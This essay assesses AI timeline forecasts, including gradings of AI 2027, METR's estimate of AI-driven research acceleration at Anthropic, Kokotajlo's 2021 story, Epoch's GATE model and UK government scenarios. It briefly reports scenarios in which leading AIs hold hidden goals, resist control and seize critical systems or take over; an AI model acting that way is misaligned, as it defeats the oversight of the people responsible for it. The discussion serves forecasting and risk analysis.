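The same 15 results can move the projected start of the takeoff by almost a year, depending on how they are averaged. The forecasters preferred to average by category because they were less uncertain about how fast computing power would grow than about what AI could do with it. Someone who thinks computing power largely determines progress could reasonably prefer the higher figures. It would have been better to choose the weights in April 2025, before anyone knew the results, though the forecasters did pick the version that made their own scenario look worse.

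They judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on pace, but that is weaker evidence. One passage describes companies training AI models to follow a written set of rules, which the authors acknowledge was already true when they published it. Other claims were vague enough to pass easily, such as that companies would update their models "frequently". The scenario did less well where it was more specific. It put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the authors thought the real lead was at most two months.

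The scenario predicted that AI products in use by late 2025 would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". In a footnote, the authors had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, but users had prompted only some of Grok's behaviour. The authors called the incident a potential counterexample and did not decide whether it counted.

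### One month behind schedule

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's grading of the scenario from October 2025, was much more generous. It gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified in August, while the scenario's authors gave the same model 74.5%. It also cites 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. On this evidence, the scenario's predictions for August had more or less come true by the end of September.

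The higher scores came from letting a model make several attempts at each problem in parallel and having a scoring system pick one. With a score of 80% instead of 74.5%, the multiplier at the end of August would be 0.62 instead of 0.19. A commenter objected that nobody outside the company knew how many attempts the model had made, and that the scoring system might not work as well on other software. The grader replied that benchmarks measure what AI can do, whatever it costs. Either kind of score could be fair, as long as the starting figure and the prediction use the same kind.

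The other numerical test was OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, where the forecast was a score of 65% by mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% at the end of September, and a few days later a system built on GPT-5 scored 70%. But both results came from a revised version of the benchmark. It was hard to say whether the new version was easier, because the revision raised one older model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%. The commenter put the best score on the original version at about 56%, which would mean progress was about 46% slower than predicted.

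Being only one month late is less impressive when the predictions are only about five months old. Progress that takes six months instead of five is running at 83% of the predicted pace. The delay is proportionally larger if the count runs from April to the start of August. The grader calculated that if everything took 25% longer, the most dramatic events would move from January 2027 to June 2027, and called that five-month delay fairly minor.

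### From 65% of pace to five months ahead

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding had moved from 2029, at the time of the first grading, to November 2027. Lifland's had moved from the early 2030s to January 2030.

Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic, which drew on data about the company's unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The report's main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards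 Potential RSI in 2027*, including its view that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. A pace of 1.9 times is an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would give a pace of about 1.7 times. This matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI. They thought the scenario would not reach that level for another five months.

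The February grading averaged many indicators, most of which measured how far AI had come, while the November comparison used a single indicator of how much AI was speeding up its own development. AI could therefore be behind the scenario on benchmark scores but ahead of it on that speed-up. If the speed-up continued, the benchmark scores would eventually catch up.

The new evidence also came from inside a company. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had continued at the same rate, apart from one jump when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The unreleased models made that argument hard to sustain. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time. So when the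 AI Futures Project graded its scenario that month, some of the most important evidence already existed but was not public.

### How firm is the November verdict?

The forecast was that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. A speed-up of 1.7 times in November is still five months early because it measures overall AI progress, which comes from both better software and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the software part, that part must accelerate by more than 1.7 times for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

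Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software progress must be roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. This range follows if software normally provides between half and two thirds of all progress. On the same assumption, overall progress that is 1.7 times as fast requires software progress that is roughly 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, which is ahead of the scenario.

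But the verdict depends heavily on the figure of 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The table shows the result for each estimate if 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

| Overall speed-up | Part due to AI | Speed-up of software research |
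|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times |
| 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 to 3.9 times |

In the scenario, software research is 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. With the estimate of 1.4, reality would be several months behind the scenario instead of five months ahead. Even at 1.5, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, reality would be roughly on schedule or a little late. By this rough calculation, uncertainty in one measurement is enough to change whether reality appears ahead of the scenario or behind it.

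METR gave other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at ordinary work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration is very uncertain, and METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

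Outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's researchers and Anthropic's staff were both unsure how to combine it. Releasing the evidence might therefore not settle the matter.

### Could AI be helping that much?

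One way to test METR's estimate is to calculate how much faster each researcher would have to work. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so doubling their speed doesn't double the rate of software progress. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that model, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software progress, so making software progress two to three times as fast would require researchers to work about four to nine times as fast.

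The required speed-up in labour then grows, because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Cotra thinks it may need to be about 10 times after several months of rapid progress. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure in informal Slack polls, putting the speed-up from the latest model at up to 12 times.

METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered them with little effort, and a person who finishes some tasks 12 times faster does not necessarily speed up the whole company by nearly as much.

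*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a lower speed-up of 7 times and calculates that a company with it would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and he estimates from the results that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model. He calculates that this would mean AI makes labour only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

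Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger than that, but suggests that experiments explain much of the rest. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but he notes that it did not rule this out for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt. Anthropic would also have good reason to run more experiments if AI was making its researchers more productive.

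OpenAI's data support the more cautious view. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. This doesn't refute METR, since Anthropic may be ahead. Which company leads affects the grading because *AI 2027* follows a single leading company. If Anthropic is that company, its speed-up is the right figure to compare with the scenario. A grader who took OpenAI as the leader would probably have found the scenario too fast.

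Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that progress has accelerated, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the authors think it likely. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He worries that some people have gone from ignoring the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 to treating it as the default.

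Mowshowitz also argues that people should have changed their minds months earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who took that estimate seriously should have found METR's figure of 1.9 much less surprising. The verdict on *AI 2027* therefore changed suddenly in November partly because people trusted METR much more than Anthropic.

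### What the multiplier assumes

A pace multiplier is useful for predicting a milestone only if its indicators tend to move with that milestone. In 2025, revenue was ahead of schedule while SWE-bench scores were far behind. The scenario was about right if revenue is the better guide to when AI will automate research, but much too fast if SWE-bench is. Averaging the indicators hides this difference, and nobody can check which indicator is best until the milestone arrives.

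Applying the multiplier also means assuming that everything in the scenario will speed up or slow down by the same proportion. One commenter on the October grading pointed out that if the first predictions come true late, the rest won't necessarily be late by the same factor. The grader also wondered whether small delays might add up, if later progress depends on AI reaching a certain level by a certain time.

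This is a serious problem for *AI 2027*, in which most progress comes from people and computing power until 2027, and from AI improving AI after that. If the first part runs at 65% of the predicted pace, coding would be fully automated in December 2027. If the same multiplier applies to the second part, superintelligence would take another 18 months. If the feedback loop is as strong as *AI 2027* predicts, it would take 12 months. If AI has to gather data slowly in fields outside AI research, a possibility that Tadepalli raises, it might take five years or more. Every indicator for 2025 would look the same in all three cases.

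The authors recognised part of this in February, when they expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years. Allowing for this moved the estimated takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about half a year to a year later than under simple scaling. They did not adopt those dates as their own forecast either. Kokotajlo expected a later start but a faster takeoff of about one year, and Lifland expected a start in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years.

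The early indicators can't do much to separate believers in the scenario from sceptics. One commenter on the October grading expected technical progress to follow the scenario fairly closely until the start of 2027, but doubted the next stage, in which AI no longer needs human help to keep improving itself. Another suggested that even a hardened sceptic would probably not have made a much larger error about 2025 than the scenario did.

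As noted in the same discussion, a rival scenario with its own numbers would make the comparison more useful. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 could publish predictions for the same benchmarks, revenues and speed-ups, and a grader could see which scenario was closer. Without one, the nearest comparison is the AI Digest survey, whose median respondent also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. That mistake was therefore common and had little to do with the scenario's unusually short timelines.

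METR's November estimate distinguishes better between forecasts because people disagreed about it beforehand. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. But Tadepalli stresses that the estimate concerns only the automation of AI research. Someone who accepts that this research will soon be automated, but thinks AI will then need years to master other fields, has no reason to change their mind about superintelligence.

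### A year in the title

Much of the public judged the scenario by the year in its title rather than by its indicators. Although 2027 was only close to the authors' most likely year, newspapers treated it first as a firm prediction and then as one that had been pushed back. In November 2026 the group itself announced that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all".

The authors' forecasts covered a wide range of dates throughout, though someone who read only the headlines would think they had abandoned a date and then returned to it. The table shows when each author, as of August 2026, expected coding to be fully automated.

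| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's 10% to 90% range covers more than 43 years. If 2027 ends without fully automated coding, that will be unsurprising under his August forecast. Even under Kokotajlo's, the chance of that outcome was nearly 50%.

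The philosopher Toby Ord warns in his essay *Broad Timelines* that people will dismiss scenarios like *AI 2027* once 2027 has passed. He argues that forecasters should be open about how wide their uncertainty is, and that people should prepare for both early and late arrivals. If the public had learned to associate the risk with one year, it might stop worrying on 1 January 2028, even though the chance of a breakthrough in the following year could be as high as ever.

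The November forecast makes the warning more pressing. If no SAR arrives in 2027 and nobody has slowed down, that will count against the authors more than it would have counted against the original scenario. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the milestone is decades away. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan should work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later.

### Checking a forecast's inputs

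Graders can check the assumptions behind a long-range forecast even when it doesn't describe a sequence of events. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report is the best-known example of such a forecast. She used biological comparisons, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI. She then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median estimate was around 2050.

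According to more recent assessments, her 2050 date is about twenty years too late, although that year is still a long way off. The assessments are based on comparing her assumptions about hardware, algorithms and spending with what has happened since, and her date with newer forecasts.

A wrong input can shift a forecast by decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI needs a million times as much effective computing power as a company could afford in 2020, which is six tenfold increases. The milestone arrives in 2050 if affordable computing power grows tenfold every five years, but in 2030 if it grows tenfold every 20 months.

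A grader can measure that growth within a few years, which tests part of the forecast. The other part remains untested because nobody knows whether six factors of ten is enough. If ten are needed, the faster growth rate gives a date of late 2036, and the original forecast was about 13 years too late instead of 20. If 18 are needed, the forecast was exactly right because two large errors cancelled out.

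Comparing the forecast with newer ones fills this gap with other people's opinions. Newer forecasters have seen more evidence, so their dates are probably better. But a twenty-year difference between two forecasts is an error in the older one only if the newer one is right. The size of the supposed error also changes whenever the newer forecasters change their minds. Lifland's median for an SAR was around 2030 before METR's report and 2027 afterwards. That change would add about three years to the error of a forecast made in 2020, even though nobody had learned anything about how much computing power the milestone needs.

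Cotra has moved a long way from her old date. She wrote in November 2026 that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. This is not her forecast, but if it proved right, the Bio Anchors date would be more than twenty years too late.

### Saying what would change a grade

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He supported this with many separate claims about computing power, algorithms, electricity, revenue and government policy, so graders have given each claim its own verdict and stated in advance what evidence would change it.

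One forecast claim is that the largest training clusters would draw about a gigawatt of power by around 2026. A grader might call it "on track" and add that the verdict will become "wrong" if no company has such a cluster running by the end of 2027. Readers can then see how much delay the grader will accept, and the grader can't quietly extend the deadline later or count a half-finished building.

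A rule of this kind would have helped the graders of *AI 2027*. If they had said in 2025 whether they would accept parallel attempts on SWE-bench, or scores from a revised version of OSWorld, they could not have reached such different verdicts from the same models.

The approach works less well for the claims that matter most. It is easy to say what would disprove a claim about electricity, but much harder to say what evidence in 2026 would show that AGI won't arrive in 2027. A scorecard that counts every claim equally can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose 16 of 20 claims are on track, and 12 of those are about companies building more data centres. Those 12 may all follow from the single fact that investors kept providing money, and all of them could come true without AGI arriving in 2027.

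## Scenarios that stop before the decisive capabilities

A scenario that ends before AGI is due can't be wrong about AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner took a position that his critics will eventually be able to check. Several well-known scenarios end in 2026 or 2030, and most of them stop before AI takes over AI research or escapes human control, the developments that people with short and long timelines disagree about most.

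### Where the scenarios end

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for a workshop on writing detailed futures, four years before *AI 2027*. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had come true, and so on to 2026. He planned to continue until he reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but he never published the later years.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends current trends instead of telling a story. It projects that the largest AI models of 2030 will be trained with about 1,000 times as much computing power as the leading models when the report came out. It uses such trends to estimate what AI will be able to do in scientific research.

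The British Government Office for Science describes five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). They replace a set from 2023 and fall into three groups, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. The OECD has described four AI trajectories to 2030, and appliedAI has made projections that cover only three years.

| Scenario | Ends | Most advanced AI described | Reason for stopping |
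|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | Assistants that do some serious economic work, without faster world growth | The author found the next part hard to write and wanted to publish the rest |
| *AI in 2030* | 2030 | Tools that write complex scientific software and help mathematicians formalise proofs | Current trends can plausibly continue until then, but can't give a date for general intelligence |
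| UK: Slow Burn, Open Frontier | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | AI that outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Policymakers need a shared baseline, and later outcomes are much more uncertain |
| UK: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Same | AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Same |
| UK: Take-Off | Same | AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Same |

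Only Take-Off includes AI that is better than experts at almost everything. In that scenario, the leading AIs have hidden goals, resist control and have gained significant power over critical systems. But they don't overtake experts until 2029, so the main narrative ends within about two years of the most important event.

### The case for an early end date

Epoch AI ends its forecast at 2030 mainly because of the evidence. Its researchers argue that computing power, investment, data, chips and electricity can keep growing on current trends until then. If a benchmark score already rises with computing power, extending the trend gives a reasonable guess at what AI will be able to do. But this method can't predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. Existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that AI finds hardest, and fixing some of AI's weaknesses may require new algorithms,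 whose arrival nobody can predict. Epoch AI therefore calls its result a "minimal baseline".

The Government Office for Science also considers outcomes after 2030 much more uncertain, but its reasons for stopping there are mostly practical. Civil servants use the scenarios to test whether a policy would work in different futures. To keep the scenarios useful for longer, the office describes broad outcomes in 2030 and avoids details about particular AI models. It has already replaced its 2023 set. At that pace, it will write another set before 2030, and by then it will know more about the following decade.

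Kokotajlo published the first five years of his scenario early to get feedback that would help him write the rest. He wanted more detail than he had found in earlier stories about AI catastrophe, which gave hardly any dates, durations or numbers. Detailed claims about the next few years can soon be checked, and the author can learn from the mistakes.

These are good reasons not to write a detailed history of 2035, but they don't justify leaving out the probability that something decisive will happen by then. When the evidence is thin, a forecaster should spread her probability over more dates, which she can do in one line.

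Extending current trends has another weakness, even for the years it covers. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* contrasts forecasts based on what AI can do today with forecasts based on how hard each task is to automate. The economist Robin Hanson used a version of the first method in 2012. He asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, extended their answers, and estimated that reaching it would take a century or longer. People who use this method often assume that AI will next learn the tasks that look most like those it can already do.

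*AI in 2030* has the same problem and acknowledges it. The paper could extend only the benchmarks on which AI was already improving. It gave proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help as an example of a task on which AI had made little progress. But AI was solving open research questions in mathematics by August 2026, so a reader who took the minimal baseline as the likely outcome would have been surprised more than three years before the end date.

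### The record of *What 2026 looks like*

The dates for most of Kokotajlo's 2021 story have now passed. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately listed some exceptions. Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) more systematically grades 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. The last column of the table gives half credit for ambiguous or partly correct claims.

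| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |

(Spicer's own totals give 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, but his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

This is impressive for a story written before ChatGPT existed, but it is some way from perfect. The score also falls each year, as one would expect from Kokotajlo's method, because each year builds on the one before and inherits its errors. Three years and 35 related claims are too few to say how fast accuracy declines, but the pattern is a reason to hesitate before writing detailed stories about the 2030s.

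Some of the claims for 2024 to 2026 are also easy to compare with events.

| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| The largest training run by 2024 uses about 5×10²⁵ operations | Epoch AI gave the same figure for the largest run at the start of 2025 |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025 | AI reached this level in late 2022 |
| The US and China are fighting over chips, with export controls, in 2024 | The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 |
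| AI-generated propaganda is a growing problem by 2024 | The expected rise did not happen |
| Developers focus on letting models run for longer before they answer in 2025 | Models that "reason" before answering became a major source of progress |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025 |

The story is sometimes right for the wrong reason. Its useful assistants of 2026 grow out of technology developers built for the game Diplomacy. When AI mastered the game, Kokotajlo noted that the achievement generalised less than he had expected. The assistants arrived anyway, so a grader who checks only the outcome would give him full credit for a partly mistaken explanation.

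Kokotajlo told Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the method had worked better than he expected and that he had never been confident every detail would happen. In 2021, he had challenged anyone who used his errors against him to produce an equally detailed story of their own from that year. That is fair, but without a rival story it is also hard to give him much credit for what he got right. One reader later wondered whether well-informed people in 2021 would have found the story a fairly standard prediction.

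The most important omission is AI speeding up the development of AI software. In the story, AI only helps to design chips, starting in 2024, with a small but growing effect. The final chapter therefore leaves out the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which may be the most important AI development of its year. Counting correct claims doesn't reveal this omission, because a grader can only mark claims that the author made.

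The record also provides little evidence about Kokotajlo's later forecasts of superintelligence. Manuel's forum post *AI 2027* quotes the introduction to that scenario, which lists "previous forecasting successes" among its foundations and then mentions the 2021 story. That success covers chatbots, chips, investment and public reactions, but not automated research or a takeover, the most disputed parts of *AI 2027*. One of the scenario's authors said in an online discussion that he felt much more confident about the part before 2027 than about the rest.

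### When readers take the last year for an ending

In a note written after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo explained that he stopped the story because the AI takeover in his unfinished draft for 2027 was difficult and confusing to write about, and he wanted to publish the earlier years first. When he wrote the story, his median was about 2029. He said the proper continuation would have reached a technological singularity between 2027 and 2029.

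Kokotajlo stopped in 2026 because he expected the decisive events to come next, so his end date implied a forecast. Readers who didn't know this could easily think he expected several more years of better chatbots. He complained that many people with timelines of more than 20 years had read the story and thought it seemed about right.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's note expected AGI in the mid-2030s and the most dramatic effects in the 2050s or 2060s. Kokotajlo asked whether they disagreed about anything else, ideally about events up to 2026. The commenter doubted self-replicating machines and the speed of later events, but didn't name any disagreement about the years in the story. If they agreed about everything up to 2026, events in those years can't show which of them was right, just as benchmark scores can't separate two AGI forecasters who expect the same scores.

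Kokotajlo would dispute that "if". He thinks the AI in his last chapter should already alarm anyone who looks closely. He challenged readers to name an ability needed to accelerate AI research or take over that the AI in the story didn't already have in a weak but rapidly improving form. If he is right, people with long timelines should have rejected the 2026 chapter, and its success counts against them. METR's findings support him on research, but someone who shares Tadepalli's doubts about other fields could still have accepted the whole story.

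This objection is weaker against an end date of 2030. Epoch AI and the British government seem to have chosen 2030 because it is a convenient round year, and neither withheld a dramatic draft about 2031. Their end date therefore doesn't show what they expect afterward. The only danger is that readers will assume little happens after 2030.

That assumption matters more when more of the probability lies just beyond the end date. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 35% chance of arriving from 2031 to 2035, and a 35% chance of arriving later or never. A scenario that stops at the end of 2030 without the milestone matches her forecast, because she gives a 70% chance that it won't have arrived by then. But she also gives it a 65% chance of arriving within ten years, and more than half of that probability falls after the scenario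 stops. If 2030 ends without the milestone and she learns nothing else, she should give it a 50% chance of arriving in the next five years.

Suppose a government is considering a training scheme for a profession that AI will take over when the milestone arrives. The scheme costs £110 million at the start of 2026 and brings £15 million in benefits each year for ten years, or until the milestone arrives if that is sooner. For simplicity, the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time within a given period, and later benefits count as much as earlier ones.

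| Milestone arrives | Probability | Average years of benefit | Average total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 30% | 2.5 | £37.5 million |
| 2031–2035 | 35% | 7.5 | £112.5 million |
| After 2035 or never | 35% | 10 | £150 million |

An official who reads a scenario in which the profession still exists in 2030, and assumes it will last, expects £150 million in benefits and a net gain of £40 million. A more careful official correctly includes the 30% chance of an arrival by 2030 but assumes that nothing changes afterwards. She expects benefits of about £116 million and still approves the scheme. With the full forecast, which continues past 2030, the expected benefits are about £103 million. The scheme is then expected to lose about £7 million, so she should have rejected it.

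An early end date can also make a good policy look useless. If a safety system takes until the end of 2030 to build, a scenario that ends that year includes the cost of building it but none of its benefit. In this forecast, the milestone has a 35% chance of arriving in the five years after the system is ready.

In medicine, for example, Epoch AI points out that the drugs regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development, so new drugs that AI helps discover are unlikely to reach the market by then. Judging AI's value to medicine only by the drugs approved by 2030 would therefore miss almost all of it, even if laboratories had many promising candidates.

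### The dispute over GATE

A model can become unreliable before the decisive event even if it has no fixed end date. In March 2025, Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, which simulates how AI could change the world economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a feedback loop in which investment buys more computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of human work. That raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment.

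Epoch assumes by default that AI can do every economically useful task once developers have used about 10³⁶·⁵ operations for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It took this number from Cotra's Bio Anchors report and allows a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5×10²⁵ operations, so the default requires about 11 tenfold increases. The share of automated work hardly changes over roughly the first five, then rises steadily to 100%.

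In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), according to the announcement, the world economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way. That is 6% to 60% a year. Investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world output.

However, Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that GATE is "likely to make poor predictions about what happens close to and after full automation". One reason is that training is valuable in the model mainly because it lets AI take over more human tasks, so spending on training falls to zero once no such tasks remain. In reality, companies might keep training AI to do valuable work that no human can do.

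One reader saw GATE's high growth rates as a sign that Epoch took AGI seriously. Another called this ironic because, as they understood it, the model greatly understates AI's effects over the next decade or two, and they cited the warning in the documentation. A third asked why anyone would publish a model that assumes AI won't cause human extinction, since that outcome would be so much worse than any other. Someone replied in GATE's defence that working through a simpler hypothetical world can produce ideas that are useful outside it.

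Epoch's position is narrower than either side's. It says that GATE mainly covers the period leading up to full automation, and that its outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts. It recommends using the outputs to understand how the process might work, not as precise numbers.

GATE leaves out tasks beyond human ability and progress in other technologies, and both omissions make it too cautious. But it also assumes that software can replace people at every task, including physical work that would need robots, which makes it too optimistic. The documentation doesn't make clear which error is larger, so the warning does not show that GATE underestimates AI.

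A more serious problem is that the model's unreliable later years affect its earlier ones, so ignoring the later years doesn't make the earlier ones trustworthy. GATE sets investment through an imaginary planner who tries to maximise people's wellbeing over all future years. At the default discount rate of 5%, wellbeing 20 years from now still counts for about 36% as much as wellbeing today. If the model is wrong about life after full automation, the planner will therefore invest the wrong amount now. Under the default settings, the planner immediately spends about 20% of world output on AI, which Epoch itself calls unrealistic, though errors about the later years may explain only part of that.

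The announcement also highlights "particularly dramatic acceleration at higher levels of automation", although the documentation warns that predictions are likely to be poor at those levels. The announcement discusses several other limitations but doesn't mention this one. The warning in the frequently asked questions is useful, but it would be more useful next to the result.

### Probabilities, statements and branches

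Authors who want to stop early can still tell readers what they think comes next, for example by publishing several scenarios with a probability for each. The Government Office for Science has published several scenarios but declared their likelihood outside the scope of its report. For the 2023 set, its researchers took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which made 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, and experts chose the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The experts weren't choosing the most likely futures, so the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show how probable that kind is.

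Readers who need a probability will have to supply their own. A reader who treats the five current scenarios as equally likely gives Take-Off a 20% chance, while one who treats the three groups as equally likely gives it 33%. If a precaution costs £10 million and saves £40 million only in a take-off, it is worth buying if the chance is above 25%. The first reader would therefore reject the precaution and the second would buy it, because of how the scenarios are grouped.

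The office argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of outcomes is unknown, and that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. The second point is a good argument against giving a probability to each complete scenario, since none will come true as written. But the three groups describe different levels of AI ability in 2030, and at most one of them can be right about the best systems that year. The office could give those levels probabilities, or at least a range, without claiming to know the rest.

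GATE has an optional setting of this kind. In Epoch's example, investors give a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, 30% that it can do at most four fifths, and 20% that it can do everything. This doubt makes them invest less than they would if they were certain of full automation. If AI then passes the halfway point, investors rule out the first possibility and divide its 50% equally between the other two, which raises them to 55% and 45%. Under ordinary probability theory, the two would stay in a ratio of three to two, which gives 60% and 40%. The difference is small here, but it favours full automation. A forecaster who publishes several scenarios should say how new evidence will change their probabilities.

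Probabilities for 2030 alone would not have been enough for the second official in the training example, who also needed to know what might happen afterwards. A second remedy is to address the period after the end date explicitly. The Government Office for Science does this by adding a short "Outlook to 2040" to each scenario. For Slow Burn, it warns that institutions could be "surprised" by a later breakthrough, which should stop readers from treating the slowdown as permanent.

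Such statements help with planning but are often too vague to score. The outlook for Augmented Growth is that the economy "could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s", or about 2.9% a year. Almost any lower number would also fit that forecast. The figure is far below GATE's 6% to 60%, even though AI in this scenario can already do most remote workers' tasks in 2030. The two aren't directly comparable, because GATE covers the whole world and assumes every task can be automated, whereas people in Augmented Growth stay involved in most work. But a reader who saw only the 2030 chapter would not learn that expectations for the next decade could differ so much.

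Kokotajlo's later note is a better example. In one paragraph, he said that his story led to an AI takeover in 2027 and a singularity by about 2029. Both claims can be proved wrong, and the second allows for some delay. The note would have been more useful in 2021, because by the time he wrote it, readers had already misunderstood the ending and outsiders had to trust his memory of what he had expected.

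The third remedy is to add branches after the end date. These don't have to be full stories like the two endings of *AI 2027*. The forecaster in the example needs only three branches, with 30% for arrival by 2030, 35% for 2031 to 2035, and 35% for later or never. She could write a detailed scenario for 2030 and a paragraph about each later branch. If she defined the milestone, a checker could score her probabilities at the end of 2030 and again at the end of 2035.

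A short branch keeps most of the advantages of stopping early. Kokotajlo's accuracy fell from 2022 to 2024, which is a reason to avoid detail about distant years, and a short branch has little detail to get wrong. The probability given to the branch may still be a poor estimate, since nobody has much evidence about the 2030s. But policymakers still assume a probability if the branch is left out, because a ten-year plan that ignores the milestone treats its probability as zero.

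Branches can't make every outcome checkable. In a branch where AI takes control from people, there may be nobody left who can compare the forecast with events. People would have to judge forecasts of that outcome before the end date, if they can judge them at all.

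## Scoring forecasts by peer judgement and internal consistency

People who want to judge a forecast often can't wait for its outcome, and a forecast that AI will take control from people is an extreme case. Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing forecasters with one another, looking for contradictions among one forecaster's probabilities, and studying how she changes her mind. Each method can produce a score long before the end date, but the score measures something other than accuracy.

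### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. The organiser can pay the prizes within days, even if the question is about the year 2100.

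Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* summarises the argument that this method rewards accuracy, although it appears to reward conformity. If all the teams expect each other to aim for the truth, the argument goes, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on.

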